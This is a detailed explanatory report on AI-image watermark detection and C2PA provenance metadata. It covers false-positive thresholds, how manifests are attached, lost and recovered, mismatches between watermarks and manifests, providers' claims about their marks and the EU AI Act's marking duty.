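A detector's "confidence" could be any of three quantities, which differ widely even for one picture. The first is the strength of the recovered signal. In the noisy copy above, 61% of the payload bits match. The second is the probability of a false alarm, the chance that an unmarked picture would match at least this well, which is 1 in 5,700 here. The third is the probability that the picture is AI-generated. The detector cannot work this out from the picture alone, because it also depends on how common generated pictures are among those it checks.

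Suppose a site for sharing AI art and a news agency's photo archive each check a million pictures with the same detector. The watermark is in 200,000 of the site's pictures but only 100 of the archive's, and 60% of the watermarked pictures are intact enough to match at least 157 bits.

| | AI art site | Photo archive |
|---|---|---|
| Marked pictures that reach 157 bits | 120,000 | 60 |
| Unmarked pictures that reach 157 bits by chance | 139 | 174 |
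| Share of pictures reaching 157 bits that are marked | 99.9% | 26% |

An editor at the archive who read "1 in 5,700" as "99.98% certain to be AI-generated" would be wrong about roughly three in four flagged pictures. A picture with exactly 157 matching bits is even less likely to be marked, because most of the marked pictures that get flagged score far higher. With a threshold of 167, fewer than one unmarked picture should pass in each collection, and a false-positive rate this low matters most where marked pictures are rare.

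The table also covers only whether a picture is marked, not whether AI generated it. Some generators add no mark, and a genuine photograph can carry one if someone retouched part of it with an AI tool or forged the mark.

### Asking for any mark or for a particular one

The expected-payload test works for a provider that puts the same payload in all its pictures, or for someone who already has a record of the picture. A fact-checker with an unfamiliar picture often has neither a shared payload to test for nor a record, and so needs blind detection, which checks whether the picture carries any valid mark.

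TrustMark's blind detector treats whatever 100 bits it reads as a damaged message, tries to repair them using the check bits, and reports a watermark if the repair succeeds. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran it on 85 unmarked images, each in four versions: untouched, compressed, halved in size and cropped. Depending on the TrustMark variant, it reported a watermark in at least one version of 5.9% to 15.3% of the images, and in 2.1% to 4.4% of all versions. They explain that a random string of 100 bits is sometimes close enough to a valid message for the repair to succeed.

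They then applied the expected-payload test to the same readings, and no image passed. The threshold was 74 matching bits, and the highest count in any comparison, including those with 50 unrelated payloads, was 71. Both tests used the same detector network, so the false alarms came from the rule for turning its output into an answer.

Blind detection can work much better than this. For example, Sander and colleagues describe reserving part of the payload for a fixed pattern that every marked picture carries. If a detector required all of 20 reserved bits to match, its false-positive rate would be about one in a million, assuming the bits behaved like fair coins, but those bits could not carry any of the message.

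Another option is a separate presence output, as in SynthID-O and WAM. Gowal and colleagues compared this output with a count of matching payload bits, setting both to a false-positive rate of 0.1% and applying their harshest version of each alteration. SynthID-O's presence output detected 99.7% of marked images, against 98.9% for matching bits. For WAM the figures were 83.4% and roughly 69%. The presence output did better even though the bit-matching test was given the correct payload. However, no formula gives the presence output's false-positive rate, so its designers have to measure it on unmarked images.

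### How often unmarked pictures really pass

The calculated false-positive rates assume that the bits a detector reads from an unmarked image behave like independent, fair coin tosses, but those from real detectors don't. Fernandez and colleagues found that one bit of their original detector came out as 1 on 95% of unmarked images. They added a correction step that removes most of the bias and the correlations between bits. After the correction, the most biased bit was still 1 on 68% of images. In a simulation of the same size, the most biased of 48 fair coins reached 52%.

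They then tested the corrected detector on 1.4 million unmarked photographs. Averaged over ten signatures, the measured false-positive rate closely followed the formula, and below one in a million it was slightly lower than predicted. This is the strongest direct check of the formula at very low rates, though it covers only one detector and one collection of photographs.

Smaller tests agree with the formula but cannot confirm such low rates. Nemecek and colleagues measured PixelSeal's scores on 500 unmarked generated images and found that a bit accuracy threshold of 0.574 held false positives to 1%, close to the calculated 0.578. The measured threshold flagged 0.2% of unmarked images after JPEG compression and 1.2% after noise. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 85 images, and the highest PixelSeal match was 158 bits, nine short of the threshold. Zero false alarms in 85 images is still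 compatible with a true rate as high as 4.2%. They calculate that showing a rate below 0.1% would take 3,688 unmarked images with no false alarms.

*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula gives the average false-positive rate over all possible keys, whereas a provider picks one key and keeps it. (For watermarks such as PixelSeal, the expected payload serves as the key.) If nine keys in ten never flag an unmarked picture and the tenth flags 10% of them, the average is 1%, but a provider that drew the tenth key has a detector that wrongly flags pictures ten times as often as the average suggests. Keys can differ in this way because unmarked pictures of one kind resemble each other. If a detector tends to return similar bits for all screenshots of web pages, a payload that resembles those bits will match screenshots too often.

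To measure the effect, they drew 1,000 keys for each watermark and tested each key on 10,000 images from each of several collections, with the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1%. They called a key bad if its actual rate was above 1.5%. The average rate stayed below 1% for all three image watermarks. But on the worst collection for each, 11.9% of keys were bad for Stable Signature, 4.8% for Tree-Ring and 4.3% for VideoSeal, an open watermark from Meta closely related to PixelSeal.

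A provider could instead set the threshold for its own key by measuring scores on unmarked pictures, as Gowal and colleagues recommend. Dao and colleagues tried this with 10,000 everyday photographs. It worked almost perfectly on other photographs from the same collection, but on different material, such as chest X-rays, the worst-case share of bad keys rose to 26.4% for Stable Signature, 11.7% for VideoSeal and 40.1% for Tree-Ring. Thresholds can also go out of date. With photographs uploaded to Wikimedia Commons from 2013 to 2025, Stable Signature had more bad keys as the gap between measurement and use grew, while VideoSeal and Tree-Ring barely changed.

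This criticism applies in principle to SynthID's image detector, but Dao and colleagues tested only the text version of SynthID and their own reconstruction of how Google probably runs it. Gowal and colleagues can also update their reference pictures as the material changes. The result gives reason to ask which pictures Google uses for calibration, but it is not evidence that the image detector raises too many false alarms.

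Dao and colleagues recommend a stricter cut-off that needs no reference pictures. If the average false-positive rate over all keys is 0.0025%, then at most 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, because any more would push the average higher. The chance of drawing a bad key and the chance of a false alarm with a good one then add up to at most 1%. With this cut-off, none of the image watermarks had a bad key on any collection, and at least 99.9% of marked images were still detected.

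The stricter rule makes damaged watermarks harder to detect. For a 256-bit payload, it raises the requirement from 148 matching bits to 161, so the noisy copy with 157 would change from "found" to "not found". The guarantee also applies only to detectors whose average false-positive rate is known from theory, not to those that rely on measured thresholds alone.

### Thresholds and scores that providers keep private

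The public rarely sees these numbers. Nemecek and colleagues found no deployed image or video watermark whose detector makes its scores public. Google's detector returns only a yes-or-no label. Amazon's is an exception, returning a graded confidence level. Nemecek's team tested PixelSeal and VideoSeal as substitutes, and worked out the threshold of 148 themselves because Meta publishes none for either.

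They argue that a claim of robustness cannot be checked without such numbers. A provider can call its mark robust at any threshold, because outsiders don't know how many unmarked pictures that threshold would flag. They would require a stated detection rate at a stated false-positive rate, measured on a shared set of altered pictures. For sensitive uses such as elections and education, they propose that a detector find at least 90% of marked items and flag no more than 1% of unmarked ones. For the most critical uses, it would have to find at least 95% and flag no more than 0.1%.

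They attribute the secrecy to commercial and technical reasons. A company gains reputation by announcing a watermark, whether or not outsiders can test it. A secure checking service costs money and may become obsolete when the rules change. The technical reason is that anyone with full access to a detector can use it to remove or forge marks, and even a public checking service lets attackers test one altered picture after another.

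Scores would make these attacks easier, because the attacker could see after each small edit whether the picture was getting closer to the threshold, whereas a yes-or-no answer changes only when the picture crosses it. Nemecek and colleagues therefore propose limiting how often the public can query a detector and giving accredited auditors more access on the provider's premises. When an auditor certifies the detector's settings, the provider could publish a cryptographic hash of them, so that the auditor can check later that the threshold hasn't changed. The proposal is not entirely consistent about who should see the threshold, since it asks providers to document it so that users and auditors can verify it, but also says that key detection parameters must stay hidden.

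Security is a much stronger reason to withhold the score for each picture than to withhold error rates. Knowing that a detector flags one unmarked photograph in a million does not tell an attacker how to change a particular picture, and readers need that rate to judge a result of "found". But a single rate would not be enough if false alarms vary with the key and the type of picture. Dao and colleagues ask designers to report false-positive rates for many keys and several kinds of content, the performance of a single key, and the reference data behind any measured threshold.

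## How C2PA metadata is attached, lost and recovered

To check a C2PA manifest, a program recalculates hashes from the file and compares them with those stored in the manifest. A single mismatch breaks the link between the manifest and the image. Watermark detectors work with probabilities instead, because a damaged watermark can still be partly readable.

C2PA (2026) defines the format in version 2.3 of its technical specification, from January 2026. Version 2.4, current in September 2026, keeps the same main parts. A companion document to version 2.4, C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification*, also describes a manifest as a bundle of assertions, claims and signatures.

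### The parts of a manifest

An assertion is a single labelled statement about a file. For an AI-generated picture, one assertion lists the actions that produced it, in this case just "created". As C2PA explains in its guide for general readers, a field called digitalSourceType shows that an AI system performed the action. Its value is trainedAlgorithmicMedia for a picture made entirely by a model. Other assertions can hold a thumbnail, the camera's lens and location, or a cryptographic hash of the file.

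A cryptographic hash is a number of fixed length calculated from any amount of data. SHA-256, one of three hash functions the specification allows, always gives 256 bits, and changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated result.

The claim lists all the assertions with a hash of each, and separates them into two kinds. The signer takes responsibility for "created" assertions but not for "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere, such as a person typing into a form. A valid signature therefore does not mean that the signer vouches for every assertion.

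The software then signs the claim with a private key and attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who holds that key. C2PA's own list of trusted authorities covers certificates for hardware and software, so the certificate usually identifies a product rather than its user. The software should also get a time-stamp from an independent service, which proves the signature existed at that moment.

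If someone rewrites an assertion, it no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they also update the hash, the signature no longer matches the claim, and they can't sign it again as the original signer without that signer's private key. They could sign the altered claim with their own key, but the manifest would then carry a different certificate.

The hard binding is the assertion that ties the manifest to one particular file, in the simplest case by a hash of the file's bytes. The manifest normally sits inside that file, so writing the hash into it would change the bytes being hashed. The software therefore leaves the manifest's own bytes out of the hash. In a JPEG file, it reserves space for the manifest with placeholder zeros, hashes the rest, and then fills in the hash and signature without changing the length. For video that arrives in fragments, the standard adds hashes for the separate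 chunks.

### What a validator checks and reports

A validator is a program that checks manifests. For each check it returns a short code, and Content Authenticity Initiative's *Validating manifests*, from a group that publishes open-source C2PA software, explains several of the failure codes in plain words. The main checks on a generated picture are these:

| Check | Code if it passes | Code if it fails |
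|---|---|---|
| Does each assertion match its hash in the claim? | assertion.hashedURI.match | assertion.hashedURI.mismatch |
| Does the signature fit the claim? | claimSignature.validated | claimSignature.mismatch |
| Was the certificate in date at signing? | claimSignature.insideValidity | claimSignature.outsideValidity |
| Was the certificate still in force, with no revocation? | signingCredential.ocsp.notRevoked | signingCredential.ocsp.revoked |
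| Does the certificate lead back to a trusted authority? | signingCredential.trusted | signingCredential.untrusted |
| Do the file's bytes match the hard binding? | assertion.dataHash.match | assertion.dataHash.mismatch |

C2PA sorts manifests into three grades. A Well-Formed manifest follows the rules of the format. A Valid one also passes checks on its signature and on the certificate's dates and revocation status. A Trusted one also has a certificate that leads back to an authority on the validator's trust list. Users can add authorities to that list, so the same manifest can be Trusted in one program and only Valid in another.

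The last check in the table tests the picture rather than the manifest. A file with a Trusted manifest can still fail it if someone changed the picture after signing and left the manifest in place. The validator detects that the bytes differ but not what changed, so altering one pixel produces the same code as replacing a face.

None of these checks tests whether an assertion is true. The specification is designed so that readers judge this themselves, based on how far they trust the signer.

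### Why harmless changes break the record

The hard binding covers the file's bytes, not the visible picture. If someone saves a PNG image in another lossless format, every pixel keeps its value, but the bytes change and the old hash no longer matches. JPEG compression and resizing also change the pixel values, though often by too little to notice. C2PA calls such a copy a rendition, and under its specification a hard binding should match only the original file. A looser test would need a rule for which changes are harmless, and a forger could then keep their changes within that rule.

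The record can also disappear entirely. A program that doesn't support C2PA may save the pixels to a new file without the manifest, and a screenshot always does. The viewer then sees no Content Credentials and gets no warning that they were lost. If a program copies the old manifest into the new file, the two won't match, which at least shows that a record existed.

| What happens | Do the pixels change? | Effect on the manifest |
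|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the file to another disk | No | None |
| A program without C2PA support saves it in another lossless format | No | Missing, or no longer matches |
| A platform resizes or recompresses it | Yes, often invisibly | Missing, or no longer matches |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Yes, slightly | Missing |
| Someone edits the date or caption stored in the file | No | No longer matches, if the hash covers those fields |
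| The certificate expires and the manifest has no time-stamp | No | No longer valid |
| Someone crops it in software that supports C2PA | Yes | A new manifest that points to the old one |

The fifth row follows from the C2PA specification's advice that software include ordinary metadata, such as the date and camera settings, in the hash where possible, because it is easy to alter. This protects a photographer's details, but a picture desk can then break the binding by adding a caption with the wrong tool.

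The sixth row covers a file that nobody has changed. A certificate is valid only for a set period, and without a time-stamp a validator can't establish that the file was signed during that period. Archives that plan to keep signed pictures for decades therefore depend on the signing software having requested a time-stamp.

### Editing in software that supports C2PA

Editing software that supports C2PA writes a new manifest for the changed picture and keeps the old one. Suppose someone crops the generated picture in such a program and exports it:

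1. The program validates the existing manifest and saves the results.
2. It copies the old manifest into the new file.
3. It writes a new manifest, which lists the crop as an action and names the earlier picture as its parent "ingredient".
4. It hashes the cropped file and signs the new claim with its own key.

The new manifest comes last in the file and is the active one. A validator checks its hard binding against the picture. A viewer can follow the link from the cropped image back to the AI generator. A collage has several ingredients, so its history branches.

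A later viewer can't test the old manifest's hard binding directly, because the uncropped picture is no longer in the file. C2PA notes that the viewer has to rely on the validation results the editing program saved. Trusting a long history therefore means trusting every program that added to it.

The recorded edit history can also have gaps. If someone crops a picture in a program without C2PA support and then opens it in one with support, no manifest lists the crop as an action. According to C2PA, whoever signs the next manifest implicitly vouches for the picture as it then stands, including the crop.

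Whether a signed file links to its source depends partly on the defaults that developers choose. In a 2026 release, the Content Authenticity Initiative (2026) changed its open-source signing tool to add the source file as a parent automatically. Before that, users had to specify the link themselves.

C2PA recommends adding a new manifest only at significant moments, such as creation or export from an editing program, because signing takes effort and may need online services. For a change that doesn't alter the picture, the software can write a lighter "update manifest", which relies on the old hash instead of adding a new one. Software may also remove some statements from an older manifest, such as a photographer's location, if the new claim lists the removal. The rules forbid removing the list of actions or the hard binding, so an editor that follows them can't delete only the AI statement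 from a generator's manifest.

### Finding a lost manifest

A soft binding is a second link, calculated from the picture's content instead of its exact bytes. It can be an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the picture's visible features. A watermark changes the picture slightly and has to be added before release, while an archive can compute fingerprints for photographs already in circulation without altering them.

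To make a manifest recoverable through a watermark, the company that makes the picture embeds an identifier in the pixels, names the identifier and the watermarking method in an assertion in the manifest, and keeps a copy of the manifest in an online repository. If a platform later strips the manifest from a copy of the picture, a checker reads the identifier from the pixels and sends it to the repository through a lookup service, which returns the stored manifest. C2PA calls a manifest that can be found this way a Durable Content Credential.

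The recovered manifest describes the original, so its hard binding still won't match the altered copy. A checker learns where the picture came from but not whether someone has since changed it. A thumbnail in the manifest can help because a person can compare it with the copy. The specification doesn't allow a soft binding to serve as a hard binding, because a soft binding is meant to survive changes and so can't show that none were made.

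C2PA keeps a list of soft-binding methods, and under version 2.4 a manifest should use one of them. Kazempourradi and colleagues counted 53 methods (44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints) on 16 September 2026. The long list makes checking harder because the assertion that names the method is lost with the manifest. A checker with only the picture has to try every detector it can get. Of the nine fingerprints, only the International Standard Content Code (ISCC) is an open standard that covers several kinds of media.

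Differences between processors can also interfere with a lookup. In the same benchmark, x86 and ARM processors converted colours slightly differently, which changed some of the watermark bits the detectors returned.

**How fingerprints match.** pHash, a simple fingerprinting method, breaks a picture into waves, as JPEG does, and keeps the coefficients of the waves that describe broad shapes. It then writes a 1 for each coefficient above the median and a 0 for each one below. Compression barely changes broad shapes, so a compressed copy's code differs from the original's in only a few bits. ISCC's image code applies a similar method to a 32 × 32 pixel greyscale version of the picture. Newer fingerprints use neural networks trained to give similar codes to altered copies of the same picture.

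A fingerprint lookup accepts near matches, so its main risk is returning somebody else's manifest, and this risk grows with the number of stored pictures. If an unrelated pair matches once in ten million comparisons, a search through a million pictures will return at least one wrong match for about one query in ten. A misread watermark is less likely to return the wrong manifest. TrustMark's message has 61 bits, so if misread messages were spread evenly over all possible values, only about one in 2.3 billion would match one of a billion stored identifiers.

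Kazempourradi and colleagues tested image fingerprints on a registry of up to 98,985 pictures, at a rate of one false match in ten million comparisons. The best methods detected up to 75.5% of altered copies, but their developers had trained them on data restricted to non-commercial use. DINOv2, the best method with a permissive licence, detected 65.0%. Near-identical pictures in a product catalogue caused most of the false matches, so an online shop would probably have more trouble than a news archive.

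In a separate experiment, the same researchers tried both watermarking and fingerprinting on the same altered copies. At least one of the two led back to the source for 69% of the image copies, and the two methods tended to fail on different copies. That share depends on which edits the researchers chose and how severe they were, so it doesn't predict how many reposted pictures a service could trace.

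The two methods can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark moved the ISCC code of 62.0% of the images past the threshold for a match. A company that computes the code before adding the watermark would be unable to match most of its own pictures, even if nobody edited them. Computing the code from the watermarked picture should avoid the problem, but controlling the order of the steps is harder when different firms supply the two methods.

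Fingerprints also pose a privacy risk. Researchers have reconstructed recognisable pictures from several kinds of fingerprint, and a manifest contains the fingerprint. So anyone who can read the manifest of an unpublished photograph might learn roughly what it shows.

### When a valid manifest and a watermark disagree

A validator checks signatures and hashes, a watermark detector reads pixels, and neither uses the other's result. The signature proves who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is complete. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that the specification does not require a signer to declare that AI made a picture. A valid manifest can therefore present a picture as a person's edited work while the pixels carry an AI generator's watermark.

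They sort pictures into four states, by whether a valid manifest and an AI watermark are present. They split the state with both signals in two, depending on whether the manifest discloses AI use.

| Valid manifest? | AI watermark found? | Name of the state | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Silent Zone | 500 |
| No | Yes | Fragile Provenance | 500 |
| Yes | No | Authenticated Content | 0 |
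| Yes, with AI disclosed | Yes | Verified Synthetic | 500 |
| Yes, with no mention of AI | Yes | Authenticated Fake | 2,000 |

The reposted picture from the first section, which had most likely lost its manifest and kept its watermark, belongs in the second row.

The researchers submitted one AI-generated, watermarked picture to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site, with two different manifests. The site showed the picture as AI-generated when the manifest disclosed the use of AI, and as edited by a person when the manifest omitted it. In both cases, the site's only warning was that it did not recognise the issuer of the researchers' certificate. A commercially trusted certificate would remove that warning.

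Their remedy is a joint check that runs both tests and flags any image that has an AI watermark and a valid manifest with no mention of AI. They tested it on 3,500 images in seven sets of 500, and it classified every one correctly. Three of the sets had gone through JPEG compression, a 10% crop or a simulated screenshot before signing. The lowest bit accuracy in these three sets was 0.902, above the threshold of 0.75 (192 of the 256 bits in PixelSeal's payload).

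The perfect score mainly confirms that PixelSeal withstands three mild edits when the checker knows the payload, because the state follows automatically once the validator and the detector are both right. All the images came from one generator, and none was a photograph. The researchers also left out the state with a valid manifest and no watermark. They consider this state arguably more dangerous than an open contradiction if the image once had a watermark that wore away, because no evidence against the manifest remains.

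The check would flag some real photographs whose signers deceived no one, since AI retouching or a forger can add a watermark to a genuine photograph. It finds that the watermark and the metadata disagree, and a person then has to work out which one is misleading.

Nemecek and colleagues knew of no deployed service that compared a file's watermark with its C2PA metadata. They suggested that C2PA could require signing software to check for an existing watermark before issuing a manifest. Software makers would then need access to other companies' detectors, which providers guard closely.

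### Microsoft's proposal for combining the layers

Young and colleagues considered which combination of manifest, watermark and fingerprint gives results reliable enough to show the public. They worked through a long list of possible alterations and attacks, assuming that a company generates and signs the picture in a secure cloud service, applies all three methods and cross-references them. They recommend that the validator first look for a valid manifest in the file and, if there is none, use the watermark to recover a valid manifest that the company signed and stored earlier.

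The watermark in this design points to a signed manifest, which holds the provenance information. This makes a false detection less harmful, because a misread identifier will usually match no record. However, the design depends on repositories, and Young and colleagues say the industry still has to settle how to run them and whether to centralise them.

They would reserve fingerprints for investigators in high-risk cases and exclude them from public results. Unrelated pictures can share a code, so they recommend that a person review each possible match, which becomes expensive at scale because the service has to store thumbnails for comparison. The false matches in Kazempourradi and colleagues' product catalogue support this caution. However, the public would get no result for pictures that only a fingerprint could trace.

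They think validation tools should show the public only high-confidence results, or at least clearly separate the weaker ones. They worry about "reversal" attacks, which make authentic pictures look synthetic or synthetic ones look authentic. Showing where a picture was edited, with thumbnails of the source images where possible, would help viewers tell a photograph with one retouched corner from a wholly generated picture.

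A validator that stops as soon as it finds a valid manifest would miss the contradiction that Nemecek and colleagues describe. Checking the watermark in every case would catch it, but would require more computation and leave more conflicts for someone to resolve.

The proposal is weakest for pictures made outside a secure cloud service. The owner of an ordinary offline camera physically controls the device, and Young and colleagues conclude that its manifests can't give high confidence unless the camera signs them inside a secure enclave, a protected part of its hardware. C2PA has begun to grade signing certificates by security level, which would let a validator treat a well-protected phone differently from a hobbyist's program. Young and colleagues expect even the best current versions of all three methods to fail against the most capable attackers, such as governments.

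## What providers say about their own marks, and what the law asks

Amazon described its marks for two successive generators, Titan and Nova, and withdrew both generators from its cloud service in 2026.

### Amazon's Titan detector

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, previewed Titan Image Generator in late 2023 with an invisible watermark in every image by default. On 23 April 2024, AWS (2024) announced a detector for that watermark. Customers could upload an image in the console of Amazon Bedrock, its service for renting out AI models, or send images automatically through a preview programming interface (API).

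In AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator and watermark detection API are now available*, the detection API returned GENERATED with HIGH confidence for an image of a green iguana made by Titan. It returned NOT_GENERATED for an image of a meerkat made by another model, Stable Diffusion XL, and the example gives no confidence level for that result.

Titan's detector gave a yes-or-no answer and a score for its confidence in the detection. AWS warned that the score may be low if someone has modified the image. In the product announcement, AWS described the score more favourably, saying it lets users judge how reliable a detection is, even for a modified image.

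### What Amazon claims for Nova

Amazon's next generators were Nova Canvas for images and Nova Reel for video. The company's AI research group, Amazon Artificial General Intelligence (2025), in *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, covers their marks in one paragraph. It makes these claims:

- Amazon made the watermark more robust to "alterations like rotation, resizing, color inversion, and flipping".
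- It embeds the watermark in every frame of a video, and both the watermark and its detector withstand H.264 compression.
- The detector covers images and video, and gives a confidence score in place of a single yes-or-no answer.
- The score reflects how far someone has edited the content, even with tools from other companies.

A six-second Reel video at 24 frames per second has 144 frames, all of them marked, so a detector that combines them could still find the watermark if some were damaged.

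The paragraph gives no test figures, such as the angle of rotation, the amount of resizing, the H.264 quality setting, the detection rate or the false-positive rate. Amazon also doesn't say what the watermark is more robust than, although Titan's is the obvious comparison. Elsewhere in the document, Amazon reports many measurements. For example, it says human judges preferred Canvas to OpenAI's DALL·E 3 on image quality in 54.5% of comparisons, and it gives 95% confidence intervals for many of its language-model scores.

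Three of the four edits Amazon names are geometric, and the fourth, colour inversion, changes pixel values. The list omits cropping and JPEG compression, though a reposted picture usually goes through at least one of them. Amazon introduces the list with "like", so the edits are examples, and the omission isn't evidence that the watermark fails after cropping or compression. Amazon says only that it adds the watermark "during the image or video generation process", which could mean in the starting noise, in the image decoder or in the finished pixels.

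Titan's detector already returned a graded level, although Amazon presents the confidence score as an improvement. The new features are video coverage and a link between the score and the amount of editing.

That link changes what a low score means. By AWS's description of Titan's score, a low value is weak evidence that the picture carries the mark, whereas by Amazon's description of Nova's, it means that someone has edited the picture heavily. An untouched phone photograph should also score low, because it never had the mark. The score can therefore measure editing only if the checker already knows that the picture came from Nova, and only if equally extensive edits lower the score by similar amounts. Amazon publishes no data on whether they do.

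### C2PA metadata on Nova's output

Amazon added C2PA metadata (Content Credentials) to everything Canvas made, but at first not to Reel's videos. According to *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Nova Reel 1.1* (2025), videos from version 1.1 have carried the metadata automatically since 17 June 2025. AWS's service card, *Amazon Nova Reel* (2025), confirms that every Reel video has the watermark and that version 1.1 also adds Content Credentials.

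A Reel manifest gives the model and the platform. A Canvas manifest also gives the type of task, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025). The task type could help a reader distinguish a text-generated picture from an edited photograph. Anyone can read both manifests with the public Verify site, but AWS's *Generating images with Amazon Nova Canvas* cautions that this works only if nobody has removed the metadata.

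Videos from Reel 1.0 have no manifest to read, so their origin can be checked only through the watermark.

### Whether anyone can use the Nova detector today

*The Amazon Nova Family of Models* promised an API "soon after launch" that would let anyone detect the watermark. There is little sign that it was ever released to the public. In its user guide for Canvas, AWS says that watermark detection is available but not where to find it. The Canvas service card mentions a "detection solution" and links to the 2024 Titan announcement for more information, but the API call in that announcement specifies a Titan model.

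*Proving Where AI Content Came From*, a post on a software developer's blog, reports that Bedrock's user guide and API reference list no page, operation or region for running the check. The author researched the post with help from a language model, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from Amazon. Amazon could still run a detector privately, but a journalist with a suspicious picture has no documented way to use one.

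Amazon has retired the generators themselves. AWS's *Model lifecycle* gave 30 June 2026 as the end date for the second version of Titan Image Generator, and 30 September 2026 for Nova Canvas and both versions of Reel. After those dates, requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement. In July, eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* reported, citing Business Insider, that Amazon was concentrating its resources on a new frontier model.

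The pictures and videos remain in circulation. C2PA is an open standard, so any C2PA tool can still read a surviving Nova manifest. The watermark is more likely than the manifest to survive a repost, but it can be read only for as long as Amazon keeps a detector running.

The blog post advises companies to keep their own record of each image they generate, including the model, request number, prompt and a hash of the file. The record remains available even if the generator is discontinued, but a cropped copy of the image would no longer match the hash.

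### Google's public detector

Google's statements about SynthID are mostly about scale. Google reported over 10 billion marked items in May 2025 (*SynthID Detector*) and over 100 billion marked images and videos a year later (*Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*). By October 2026 the figure was more than 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). The last two figures imply more than 500 million new items a day. All three figures count marks at creation, so they show how widely companies use SynthID but not how many marks are still readable.

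On 7 October 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced that Google's standalone site for identifying AI-generated content was open to everyone. Google had limited the site to selected testers for over a year, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026). Before the site opened to everyone, people could check files in the Gemini app, and later in Chrome and Search as well.

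The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says Apple will join soon. The list does not cover every company whose output carries SynthID, as Rijsbosch and colleagues also found it in output from Runway.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the detector site accepts 20 file formats and gives one of two answers, with no score. "Watermark detected" means that an AI model using SynthID probably made or edited the file. "Watermark not detected" means that the detector found no confident signal. For video and audio, the site also flags the segments that carry the mark, which can show that someone inserted a generated clip into a longer recording.

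Google says in its FAQ for the site that heavy compression and editing make detection less accurate, so it asks users to upload the best copy they can find. It adds that the detector may, in very rare cases, report a mark in a file that never had one. Google advises collecting more than one piece of evidence because no signal is completely robust. It had sounded more confident in its 2025 announcement, which described a mark that "remains detectable" through sharing and a range of transformations.

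Rijo found no accuracy rates in the site's documents. The closest figure is the 99.7% detection rate from Google's own tests of SynthID-O, the variant for partners, and that rate may not hold for the public site's detector.

Google's terms ban automated bulk checking and set daily limits, which hinders both attackers and researchers who want to measure the error rate. Google also announced wider checking tools for its cloud customers in its May 2026 post. daily.dev's summary of the post describes an API that identifies AI-generated media from Google's models and others.

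Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini checks for the watermark and then also uses its own reasoning to respond. Its reply may therefore combine the result of the watermark check with a judgement based on how the image looks.

### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI puts both an invisible watermark and a C2PA manifest on its images, so anyone can check a picture from ChatGPT on Google's site or on OpenAI's own. The results can differ because Google's site checks only for the watermark, while OpenAI's also checks for the manifest.

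OpenAI publishes no survival rates for the edits it lists as damaging. As a partner, it also depends on Google for the mark's design.

Meta announced in February 2024 that photorealistic images from its Meta AI feature carry visible labels, invisible watermarks and embedded metadata. Unusually, Meta also publishes research watermarks that anyone can test, including PixelSeal and VideoSeal. Results for these watermarks don't establish how the mark in Meta's products performs, because the company has disclosed little about that mark.

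The table compares the providers' statements. PixelSeal is there as an example of an open release, not as a description of Meta's products.

| | Watermark | C2PA metadata | Public detector | Form of the answer | Published test figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan | All images | Yes, in later documentation | Offered in 2024, not documented now | Generated or not, with a confidence level | None given |
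| Amazon Nova | All images and videos | All Canvas images; videos from Reel 1.1 | Promised, not documented | Confidence score | None given |
| Google SynthID | Images, video and audio | A growing number of tools | Yes, since 7 October 2026 | Detected or not; marked segments for video and audio | For the partner variant only |
| OpenAI | SynthID since May 2026 | Images since 2024 | Yes | Detected or not, with details from the manifest | None given |
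| PixelSeal (Meta) | Any image the user chooses | Not included | Yes, as open software | Payload bits, with no official threshold | Yes, for each edit |

### How far a provider's word goes

A provider's statement is good evidence of which products add a mark, when they started, and what its detector returns. Outsiders can check much of this, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did. A company also has little reason to exaggerate its own system's weaknesses, so OpenAI's list of damaging edits and Google's warning about compression deserve more weight than general claims of robustness.

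Such statements are poor evidence of how often a mark survives. Suppose two companies both claim that their watermark withstands resizing. The first company's detector finds 99% of marks after a picture's width and height are halved, and wrongly flags one unmarked picture in a million. The second company's detector finds 60% after they are reduced by a tenth, and wrongly flags one in a hundred. Both companies could defend the claim, because "withstands" has no agreed meaning.

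To test a provider's claim, outsiders need to know the exact edit and its intensity, the number and kind of pictures, the share of marks detected, the false-positive rate and the loss of picture quality. Amazon gives none of these for Nova. Its claims may still be true, since training on rotated and flipped examples, as many developers do, could well produce the resistance it describes. But without those details or access to a detector, nobody outside Amazon can tell whether the mark in a Nova picture is still readable after the picture is rotated by five degrees.

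### The duty in Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act applies to companies that provide AI systems generating synthetic audio, images, video or text. It requires them to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. A visible logo alone would not meet this requirement.

The technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The Act lets providers take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art. It does not define the four words or attach a number to any of them. In terms of the measures used so far, a plausible reading is this:

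| Requirement | Question it raises | C2PA metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Can a checker learn that AI made the content? | Yes, if the manifest declares it | Yes, if a detector is available |
| Interoperable | Can other companies' tools read the mark? | Yes, through an open standard | Usually only with the provider's detector |
| Robust | Does the mark survive editing and compression? | Rarely | Often, depending on the edit |
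| Reliable | How often is the answer wrong? | Forgery requires a signing key, but a signer can leave AI out | Depends on the threshold and the false-positive rate |

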